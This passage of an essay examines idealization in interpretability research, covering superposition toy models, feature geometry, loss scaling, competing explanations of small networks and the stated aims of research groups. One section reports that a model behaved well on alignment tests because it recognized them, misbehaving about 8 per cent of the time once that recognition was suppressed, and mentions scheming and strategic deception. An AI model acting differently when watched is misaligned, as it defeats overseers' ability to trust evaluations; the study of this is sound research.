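Mendel saw three possible outcomes: a collection of separate explanations for each shape, an addition to the theory of superposition, or a new theory that replaces it. To illustrate the third, he imagined a space in which the distance between two sentences measures how much their meanings differ. A sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about other boats and about other blue things. A method that looks for clusters would find both groups, but they would be a by-product of how the space is organized. Sparse autoencoders may be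 finding by-products of this kind.

### Interference that helps

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of the months that leaves the 2022 equation unchanged. They divided Wikipedia text into about 1.8 million chunks, recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained, and trained the toy network to store and reproduce these records. The features are still known, since they are words, but they now occur together as they do in real text.

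When features occur together, interference can carry useful information. Suppose two features always have the same value *f* and share one dimension, each with a direction of length 0.71. The reading of the first feature then gets *f*/2 from the feature itself and *f*/2 from the other, which add up to the correct value, *f*. This arrangement also works with smaller weights. If each of the twelve months has a direction of length 1, the squared lengths add up to 12, but if a circle in two dimensions captures the months' pattern of occurrence, a total of 2 is enough. Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks weights, therefore favours the circle.

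To see when each arrangement appears, the researchers generated 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it stored them as pairs of opposites, as in the 2022 work. With 12, it gave each feature a separate direction. In the networks trained on real text, related words formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions. The clusters faded by 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay.

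The circle of months also appears in the word records before anyone trains a network on them. A circle inside a language model may therefore reflect how often words occur together, and need not be part of a calculation. This would fit Llama, which represents the months on a circle but adds in decimal. Prieto and colleagues do not think correlations explain every such structure. For cases without correlations, they introduce a distinction between features that code presence and features that code a value.

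### Counting along a curve

The best evidence that a language model computes with a curved representation comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study of where Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in prose with a fixed maximum line length. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" and the space before it would bring the line to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51. Haiku receives only tokens, so it has to work out the line's length and compare it with the limit.

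Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, or one-dimensional manifold, with 95 per cent of its variation in six dimensions. A linear probe could still predict the number of characters so far almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, so the probe's success did not show that Haiku stores the count along a straight line. The researchers explain the shape as a compromise between using a separate dimension for every count, which would be wasteful, and using a single dimension, which would not keep the counts distinct enough.

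In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten features described the same curve, each active over a range of counts. One was active for counts of about 35 to 55, for example, and another for about 45 to 65. Interpolating between neighbouring features reproduced the curve well, with slight kinks.

When the researchers removed the six dimensions, Haiku's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations in those dimensions with the averages for another count changed where Haiku broke the line. The curve also helped explain how Haiku compares the current count with the line width. Some attention heads rotate the count curve so that it lines up with the line-width curve at a particular offset, which gives a high score when a certain number of characters remain.

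Gurnee and colleagues say that dictionary features impose a "complexity tax" because they break one quantity into many pieces and interactions. But describing a curve takes researchers a lot of time and is straightforward only when they already know which quantity to look for. Gurnee and colleagues found this one by starting from the dictionary features.

### How loss falls with width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, returned to the simplest toy model, in which features are independent, to explain why a language model's loss falls as a power of its size. They focused on width, the number of dimensions *m* in a model's vectors.

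In their version, feature *i* is present with probability *p*ᵢ and, when present, has a strength between 0 and 2. The network stores and reads the features as in the 2022 model, and every error counts equally, so a feature is important only if it is frequent. They varied the weight decay to control superposition separately from the data. With strong decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions, which they call weak superposition. When they reversed the decay so that it pushed every direction towards length 1, the network represented nearly all the features, which they call strong superposition.

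Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out. In the ideal case it is

L = (4/3) Σ_{i>m} pᵢ,

where 4/3 is the average squared strength of a feature that is present. If *p*ᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces it by only 13 per cent. If the frequencies do not follow a power law, neither does the loss.

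Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference, and each squared error is roughly the squared overlap of two directions. If *n* directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1))),

which is close to 1/√m when *n* is much larger than *m*. Squared overlaps are then about 1/m, and so doubling the width halves the loss. In the trained toy networks, this held for a wide range of feature frequencies. The loss fell faster only when α was above about 1.5, a boundary that the researchers observed but did not derive.

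For the comparison with language models, they treated each token as a feature and used the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. They examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses with

L = C/m^a + L₀,

where L₀ is the part that does not depend on size, such as the unpredictability of text. The exponent *a* was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied 0.88 ± 0.06. Strong superposition predicts 1. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so weak superposition would predict a very slow fall.

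In Luo and Chua's terms, this is measurement de-idealization. It keeps every false assumption, including independent features and a network with no transformer layers. The test is more demanding than the 2022 comparison with InceptionV1 because it checks a number, not just the direction of an effect.

It does not confirm the mechanism, however. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the result for token directions does not show that training arranged them in any special way. Other theories also predict that loss falls as 1/m, although Liu, Liu and Gore think the ones they cite apply mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. Real models also become deeper as they become wider, so the explanation holds only if the loss that depends on depth falls at a similar rate. The researchers have only an informal argument that it does, and they expect depth to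 matter more above 70 billion parameters.

They also suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. The researchers behind SoLU and weight-sparse networks wanted the opposite.

### Which of these models contradict one another

| Account | Main assumption | What it explains | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directions | Features are rare and unrelated | Polysemantic neurons, loss falling with width | Dictionary features, exponents near 1 in language models |
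| Accidental sharing | Starting weights are random | Polysemantic neurons in layers with spare room | Mathematical argument |
| Training examples as features | The training set is small | Memorization, double descent | Replicated toy experiments |
| Correlated features | Features occur together as words do | Clusters, the circle of months | Resemblance to structures in language models |
| Curves and circles | One quantity can occupy several dimensions | Ordered days and months, character counts | Interventions in Claude 3.5 Haiku |

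Several of these accounts are compatible. Henighan and colleagues used the 2022 equation with a limited number of examples, and the 2022 behaviour returns as that number grows, much as the ideal gas law returns when the van der Waals corrections go to zero. Jermyn's repeated example shows that one network can contain both kinds of feature. Prieto and colleagues also kept the equation but changed the statistics of the data, so independence becomes a special case. Limiting the examples and changing the data statistics are both intra-model de-idealizations in Luo and Chua's sense. Accidental sharing and a shortage of room can also occur in the same layer.

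*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) goes further, claiming that all the toy models in the literature implicitly share one way of generating data. It also disputes the emphasis on correlation, arguing that dictionary errors such as feature splitting depend on how often features occur together. Two independent features that are each present 80 per cent of the time are uncorrelated, but they occur together 64 per cent of the time.

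The models seem to conflict over weight decay. Liu, Liu and Gore say that it suppresses superposition, whereas Prieto and colleagues find that it encourages correlated features to share dimensions. The results differ partly because the two papers count different things. Liu, Liu and Gore count a feature as represented if its direction is longer than 0.5. If twelve months were spread evenly on the two-dimensional circle described above, each would have a direction of length 0.41, so this measure would miss all of them even if the network could recover every one.

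The clearest contradiction is about the arrangement of directions. Mendel wants to explain it, while Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) want to remove its effect on comparisons between networks. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, they ask whether two networks represent the same features, using a theory that assumes features are uncorrelated. Standard similarity measures depend on how each network arranges its directions as well as on which features it represents. By their formula, two networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, with unrelated random arrangements, score about 0.09 out of 1. Two networks with fewer features in common can score higher if they compress their features less. The researchers therefore recover the features with sparse autoencoders before comparing networks, which gave higher similarity scores in pretrained vision and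 language models.

This is close to Weisberg's example of weather forecasters, because researchers make contradictory assumptions for different purposes. They can ignore the arrangement of features when asking whether two networks represent the same things, but not when asking how a network uses them. Gurnee and colleagues also choose descriptions by purpose, using dictionary features to get oriented, the six-dimensional space for interventions, and the curve to follow the computation. But they regard these as complementary views of one object rather than rival models.

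Few of these researchers argue that the disagreement should last. Prieto and colleagues call the standard account incomplete and extend it. Mendel considers it plausible that researchers will only ever have a collection of separate explanations, but calls this the pessimistic option and gives substantial probability to a replacement theory. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) had already proposed a different basic unit, the polytope, a region of activation space within which the network acts as a linear function. Most of the current variety looks like unfinished Galilean idealization, and the main exception is the comparison of networks.

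### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers can also end up with several accounts because their tests cannot distinguish between them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and unlike multiple-models idealization, researchers do not choose it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for underdetermination by fixing the behaviour to explain and the standards for explaining it, then counting the explanations that met those standards.

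They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively. In one search, they found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still gave every right answer with the rest removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

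In the other search, they started from two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that matched each formula's intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons always affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would. They found 159 matches, including some for each formula.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

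The blog post *Paper Spotlight* gives an example that is easy to check by hand. One neuron copies the first input, *h*₁, another copies the second, *h*₂, and a third, *h*₃, is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The network outputs 1 when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is more than ½. One can group this sum as

(h₁ − h₃) + (h₂ − h₃),

which means "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first". One can also add 1 to the sum and to the threshold and group it as

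(1 − h₃) + (h₁ + h₂ − h₃),

which means "not both, and at least one". The output neuron is an OR gate on the first reading and an AND gate on the second. The post concludes that both are correct, and that an interpretation can still be useful for revealing that a network has learned the wrong lesson.

These two readings rearrange the same arithmetic and agree about every neuron, so the choice between them may matter little. The 85 circuits differ more seriously because they use different parts of the network. But a circuit that works alone is not necessarily the one the whole network relies on, and several may contribute at once. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so agreement on all of them is easy to achieve.

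Méloux and colleagues consider several responses to finding many explanations for the same network. One is to accept them all, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Another is to tighten the standards, for example by requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

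Weak tests also make it harder to choose between accounts of features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and others in which sparse autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Interventions do not always distinguish between accounts either, since changing the count in Haiku's six-dimensional space moves the line break whether one describes that space as ten features or as one curve.

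## Whether one complete account is the aim

When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, researchers can keep looking for a single account or accept several. Weisberg sorts idealizations by which of these the modeller intends, so the stated aims of interpretability groups matter. These stated aims differ, and one large group has changed its aim.

### What research groups say they want

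The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability papers, describes the 2021 framework as a way to reverse-engineer models, demonstrated on small toy models. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that reverse engineering involves splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. They work at more than a dozen institutions, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so this is about as close as the field comes to a common programme. But they also say that how much of a network needs describing depends on the goal. For example, an engineer who wants to remove one unwanted behaviour needs to know less than an auditor who has to rule out every hidden one.

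Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* expresses the company's belief that engineers can build frontier systems that people understand.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for complete reverse engineering. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had already moved away from that goal when Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. In his introduction, Wiblin suggests that identifying 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should be enough to help, if other techniques fill the gaps. The team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. It now chooses problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress by success on concrete tasks.

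Its main example comes from Anthropic's usual alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that tracked this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They knew very little about how Sonnet recognized a test, and dictionary features did no better than this direction. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction itself could have contained something that causes misbehaviour, but doubts that it did.

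The team thinks that networks contain some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics. It is willing to ignore the heuristics or bound their effect, and accepts the resulting "inherently incomplete understanding". This looks closer to minimalist idealization, but a minimalist leaves factors out because they make no difference, and the team says that the heuristics do matter for performance. It is not multiple-models idealization, because the team isn't proposing to keep several contradictory accounts.

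In the same document, the team warns against toy models, which it groups with very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, because people who study them can easily end up investigating quirks that no frontier model shares. The team doesn't forbid such work but wants a stronger justification for it. Nanda had earlier complained about detailed research proposals on toy models that include no step for checking the result in a real language model. Yet the team names superposition as a reasonable priority for people who expect future AI to be very different, because the topic has stayed relevant for years and across architectures. So the objection is to toy-model results that nobody checks, and those on superposition have had at least some checking.

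Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind weight-sparse transformers, replied within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he presents as his personal opinion. He says that the goal is to "fully understand how neural networks work". His reasons are that some hypotheses, such as whether a model is scheming, are hard to tell apart by looking at outward behaviour, and that knowledge of why a safety method works is more likely to carry over to AI systems unlike today's. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

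Another reply, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to judging interpretability by tasks. Methods that look inside a network take more resources than methods that don't. If both compete on the same score, the work that survives is whatever beat the less demanding method, whether or not it led to any understanding. DeepMind's team answers that a task can test understanding. For example, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who don't know the goal try to find it. This works when somebody already knows the right answer, but it is less clear how to score an explanation of something nobody put there.

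### What they did when they had the means

Anthropic's work fits its early statements fairly well. Elhage and colleagues said in 2021 that they would work on the missing MLP layers, and by 2025 the same group had partly explained such layers in a production model. The main obstacle at first was a lack of method, not computing power. Anyone who could train the attention-only networks could also have trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, but nobody knew how to interpret its neurons until researchers applied dictionary learning to them. Computing power mattered more when the researchers moved to Claude 3 Sonnet.

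Anthropic's researchers used more computing power to build larger dictionaries that still assumed features were sparse, single directions. When Gurnee and colleagues described character counts as a curve, they kept the dictionary features as well. Anthropic's researchers therefore look Galilean about the parts of the network and less so about features.

Gao's aim is the most clearly Galilean, but he and his colleagues pursued it by training simpler networks. He proposes working back up to more complex ones in steps. The first, which nobody has completed, is to build an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1. What researchers learned from it would help them build an interpretable GPT-2. He expects to find recurring patterns in small models that make better methods possible.

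DeepMind's team had the computing power to run sparse autoencoders on frontier models, where they worked without anything breaking, and it found designs that reduced the reconstruction error. It then gave the work a lower priority because it could not say how much a smaller error mattered. The team could have continued de-idealizing but chose not to, which counts against a Galilean reading of its present work. But it also mostly stopped seeking a general model, rather than adopting a second partial model of the network as a weather forecaster would.

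### The case for keeping several models

Research groups might need several incompatible models even if few say they want them. The argument that they do need them, which Weisberg takes from Levins, has three premises: the goals of modelling conflict, the conflict is permanent, and a set of models serves those goals better than any single model could.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober disputed the conflict in 1993, arguing that generality, realism and precision need not compete, since adding a factor to a model can make it both more realistic and more general. For example, the van der Waals equation includes more causes than the ideal gas law and covers more conditions. It also gives equally definite numbers, once its two additional quantities, *a* and *b*, have been measured for each gas. Orzack and Sober also doubted that agreement among several false models is evidence for anything, unless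 there is reason to think one of them is true.

Levins replied that he had described a strategy for working scientists, and that a formal analysis of finished models misses how scientists build and revise them. This reasonably defends the strategy, but makes it harder to show that the conflict between goals is permanent. If the goals conflict because people have limited time, data and computers, some of those limits can change.

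Dictionary learning offers a fairly clean test. With a dictionary of fixed size, a sparse autoencoder can improve its accuracy only by becoming less sparse. A larger dictionary can improve both, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that, in the limit, the dictionary has one entry for every activation vector in the data. Each reconstruction is then perfect and uses only one feature, but the dictionary is just a copy of the data.

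Suppose there are 20 independent properties, each of which is present half the time and adds its own direction to the activations. A dictionary with one entry per property reconstructs the activations perfectly, with 10 active features on average. A dictionary with one entry for each of the 1,048,575 possible combinations is just as accurate and needs only one active feature, but anyone who wants to know what a single property does must look through the 524,288 entries that include it. The tradeoff is therefore between accuracy, sparsity and dictionary size, and more computing power does not remove it.

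Whether the conflict makes several dictionaries necessary depends on the network. If exactly 20 features are active on every token, a dictionary that contains all of them has no error with 20 active features, so 20 is the best number to use. But suppose all the feature directions are perpendicular and the squared strength of the *i*th strongest feature is proportional to 1/i². Keeping the 10 strongest features then leaves out about 6 per cent of the total squared strength, and keeping 100 leaves out about 0.6 per cent. No number is clearly best, so different users could reasonably choose different ones.

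The 2022 toy model generates data with a definite set of features, while the long tail of heuristics that DeepMind describes sounds more like a case without one. The large errors of existing dictionaries are consistent with either case, so it remains unproven that the trade-off is permanent for language models.

A second test is the choice between detail on one prompt and generality. An attribution graph describes a single prompt in detail but can be wrong about others. A table of all the connections between features would be general, but interference makes it hard to read. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, observes that many methods for explaining AI distort a model's general behaviour to describe one case. This is an unusual form of idealization, since natural scientists usually distort particular cases to reach something general.

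A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asked whether researchers might end up with explanations that cover every relevant region of the data but no global explanation. Exact local explanations are easy to get in simple networks. A network that computes |x| returns *x* for positive inputs and −x for negative ones, and one general statement covers both. But a layer of 50 ReLU neurons with 50 inputs can have as many as 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) patterns of active and inactive neurons, each with its own linear formula, which is too many for anyone to keep track of. The layer's 2,550 weights and biases specify it completely, so a short general description does exist, but it doesn't tell people much.

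The claim that a set of models serves better than a single model has the best support. DeepMind's team found dictionaries useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, and labelled data better once the target was clear. The team has no plan to merge the two. But researchers have no rule for combining a dictionary, a probe and an attribution graph when they disagree, whereas a forecaster can combine the outputs of three weather models into one forecast.

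Walmsley goes further and denies that multiple-models idealization is a kind of idealization. This view has some merit for neural networks, because each toy model has its own false assumptions and the decision to keep several models doesn't add a new one. That decision is a policy about models, and a group can adopt it even while regarding each model as temporary.

### A complete description that nobody can read

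The Galilean reading has a different problem, because it ultimately aims for a complete representation of the target. Luo and Chua say that physicists never have such a representation, but the weights of a language model already are one.

In 1966 Levins gave three reasons why nobody could use a complete model of an ecosystem. It would have too many parameters to measure, its equations would be impossible to solve, and any solutions would mean nothing to us. Only the last reason applies to a language model, because researchers who have the weights already know every parameter and can compute the output for any input. They have a complete account in that sense before they begin, so completeness is not the goal of interpretability research.

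One could object that the weights are the network itself and not a representation of it. Either way, no detail is missing, so researchers cannot be trying to restore any. They must want a complete description that people can understand, which may not be possible.

The size of models is one reason for doubt. Reading the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B at one per second would take about 250 years. Small networks are not necessarily easy to understand either. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, presents a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

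A commenter on Gao's post considered several definitions of full understanding and rejected each. If it means that a person can answer any question about the model, it is unattainable, because the model has absorbed too much detail from the world for one person to hold. Looking up the relevant details for each question would not solve this, because to be certain of an answer, the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it, which requires considering all the detail again. If good heuristic arguments are enough, the commenter sees little difference between the ambitious programme and the pragmatic one.

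The objection about detail is weaker than it looks, because a description could be complete if it explained how every part of a network works and left the stored facts in a table. Elhage and colleagues' comparison of a one-layer network to a database suggests this kind of description, and the account of the network that adds modulo 113 comes close to providing one. A complete account is therefore a coherent aim, and people can sometimes nearly achieve it for small networks. Nobody knows whether language models have a description like this, which depends on how compressible their computations are.

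The point about hidden structure is harder to answer. Adversarial tests by Bushnaq and colleagues showed that a short list of important parts doesn't guarantee that researchers can ignore the rest. DeepMind's team also raises the problem of self-repair. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts compensate, so the experiment understates what the removed part was doing.

Gao accepts that "full understanding" has no watertight definition and proposes to measure progress towards it. Researchers could write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to simulate the feature's values, and put those values back into the network. If the network still performs well, the explanation has captured what mattered. He reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he and others can think of. Researchers therefore have to use weaker measures, but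 they can move to stricter ones as techniques improve.

Another question is how much error is tolerable. Luo and Chua discuss the approximation sin θ = θ, which is exactly true only at zero. The error is about θ³/6, so the approximation is 0.17 per cent too high at 0.1 radians and 19 per cent too high at 1 radian. An astronomer can compare that error with the accuracy of her instruments to decide whether it is acceptable. DeepMind's team had no comparable standard for sparse autoencoders. Calling a description "nearly complete" therefore means little unless its use is specified.

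*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both visions, proposes leaving complete understanding to another AI system. Researchers would train this assistant on a task such as predicting a model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers people's questions using only that list. The post argues that with enough data the assistant should come to understand the model completely, and that people can often check its answers. Even if this works, people would have correct answers only to the questions they thought to ask, and the complete account would be inside the assistant, another network that nobody can read.

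### Assumptions that nobody plans to remove

Some criticisms of Weisberg's taxonomy apply especially to toy networks. Rohwer and Rice, for example, propose a fourth kind of idealization that fits the first superposition experiment better than Weisberg's three do. A model of this kind represents no actual system, so it makes no sense to ask how far researchers have got in removing its false assumptions.

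Rice's objection that models don't decompose (he also calls some of them holistic distortions) applies more to some toy networks than to others. Researchers could give the 2022 toy model more realistic data without changing its equation. The attention-only transformers are closer to what Rice has in mind, because adding a term to their equations can't make up for the missing MLP layers.

Angela Potochnik, whose 2017 book Luo and Chua discuss, holds that scientists keep some idealizations permanently because they never aimed to make the model more accurate. She also holds that scientists make little effort to control the influence of these idealizations. Luo and Chua accept that practical reasons can favour a simple model even after a better one exists, but they maintain that anyone using the simple model must still show why it can be trusted.

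DeepMind's position shows why it helps to separate the two claims. The team may never describe the messy heuristics, so that omission could well be permanent. But it still insists on testing its methods on tasks and drops those that fail. Permanent idealization combined with testing fits Luo and Chua's view better than Potochnik's. The tests are only as good as the tasks, though. The team points out that a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions could do well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

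Sorting idealizations by aim is also difficult because the aim can change while the mathematics stays the same. DeepMind's team took up sparse autoencoders as a step towards complete reverse engineering, and now uses them as one of its tools for generating hypotheses. On Weisberg's scheme, that change of aim changed the kind of idealization, and a different group using the same autoencoder may be engaged in another kind. This is not a flaw if the scheme is about modellers, but it means that nobody can classify a toy model without knowing its users' aims, and that an old paper may describe aims its team no longer has.

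### Idealized explanations of networks

Philosophers of AI have mostly applied idealization to methods that explain single decisions. Sullivan distinguishes how an explanation simplifies a network from how the network simplifies the world, which are easy to confuse. Toy models of language models are simplifications of the first kind.

Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that feature-importance methods are minimalist idealizations. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear formula to a model's behaviour around one input. If a model rejects a loan application, LIME might identify the applicant's debt as the factor that made the most difference. The formula is inaccurate for the model as a whole, but Fleisher argues that this inaccuracy helps by removing distractions from the main cause.

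Sullivan agrees that these methods aim at minimalist idealization and doubts that they succeed. She proposes tests for success. One requires the simple model to give the same output as the original for every input. In experiments that she cites, the best method agreed with the original only about 85 per cent of the time. Another test is about what the explanation leaves out. If *X* is the full set of input features, *I* is the set that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and *b* is the original model, then

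b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y ⊂ I.

Removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features must leave the decision unchanged. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested feature-importance methods in exactly this way, but other researchers had built models in which LIME and a similar method, SHAP, failed to reveal the most important feature.

Mechanistic interpretability, which explains networks by their internal parts, has come closer to running Sullivan's second test. Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside a circuit with average values and checked that the network could still do the task. Bushnaq and colleagues went further and searched for harmful combinations of removals, as "every Y" requires, and their decomposition did not pass. By Sullivan's standard, even some of the field's most careful explanations are not yet successful minimalist idealizations, though they may be good enough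 for a narrower purpose.

Sullivan suggests multiple-models idealization as a possible remedy. LIME, SHAP and methods that look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision could each cover a different aspect of a model, and fooling all of them at once would be harder. Attacks designed against LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed against SHAP did affect LIME. But users would need a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, and seeing several explanations at once can confuse people. Sullivan thinks the approach may be useful only to engineers who audit models. Interpretability researchers do roughly similar work, so her reservation applies less to their use of it.

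Other philosophers expect more from a single account. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that explaining AI piece by piece fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding the whole. They recommend the strategies that biologists use to discover how the parts of an organism work together, although biologists have learned a great deal without a complete account of any animal. In 2025, Iwan Williams and colleagues called for philosophers to help examine the concepts and explanatory strategies that interpretability researchers take for granted.

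Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer the strongest support for the Galilean view. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is therefore well defined. If so, researchers who start from different toy models have an explanation to converge on. The many circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in one tiny network are a problem for this view, at least if it requires a single explanation for each behaviour. A defender could reply that some of those circuits match the network's actual computation better than others and that the tests were too weak to show it.

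A separate literature covers how networks simplify the world. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that deep learning models represent real targets, but only as highly idealized models, meaning that many of their parts, and their overall structure, cannot be matched to particular aspects of the target. Finding a dictionary feature for the Golden Gate Bridge or Arabic script does not refute this, because it shows only what a direction in the network responds to and how it affects the output. A network could have a clear feature for a false belief about the bridge, and a complete explanation of the network would include that belief even though it is false.
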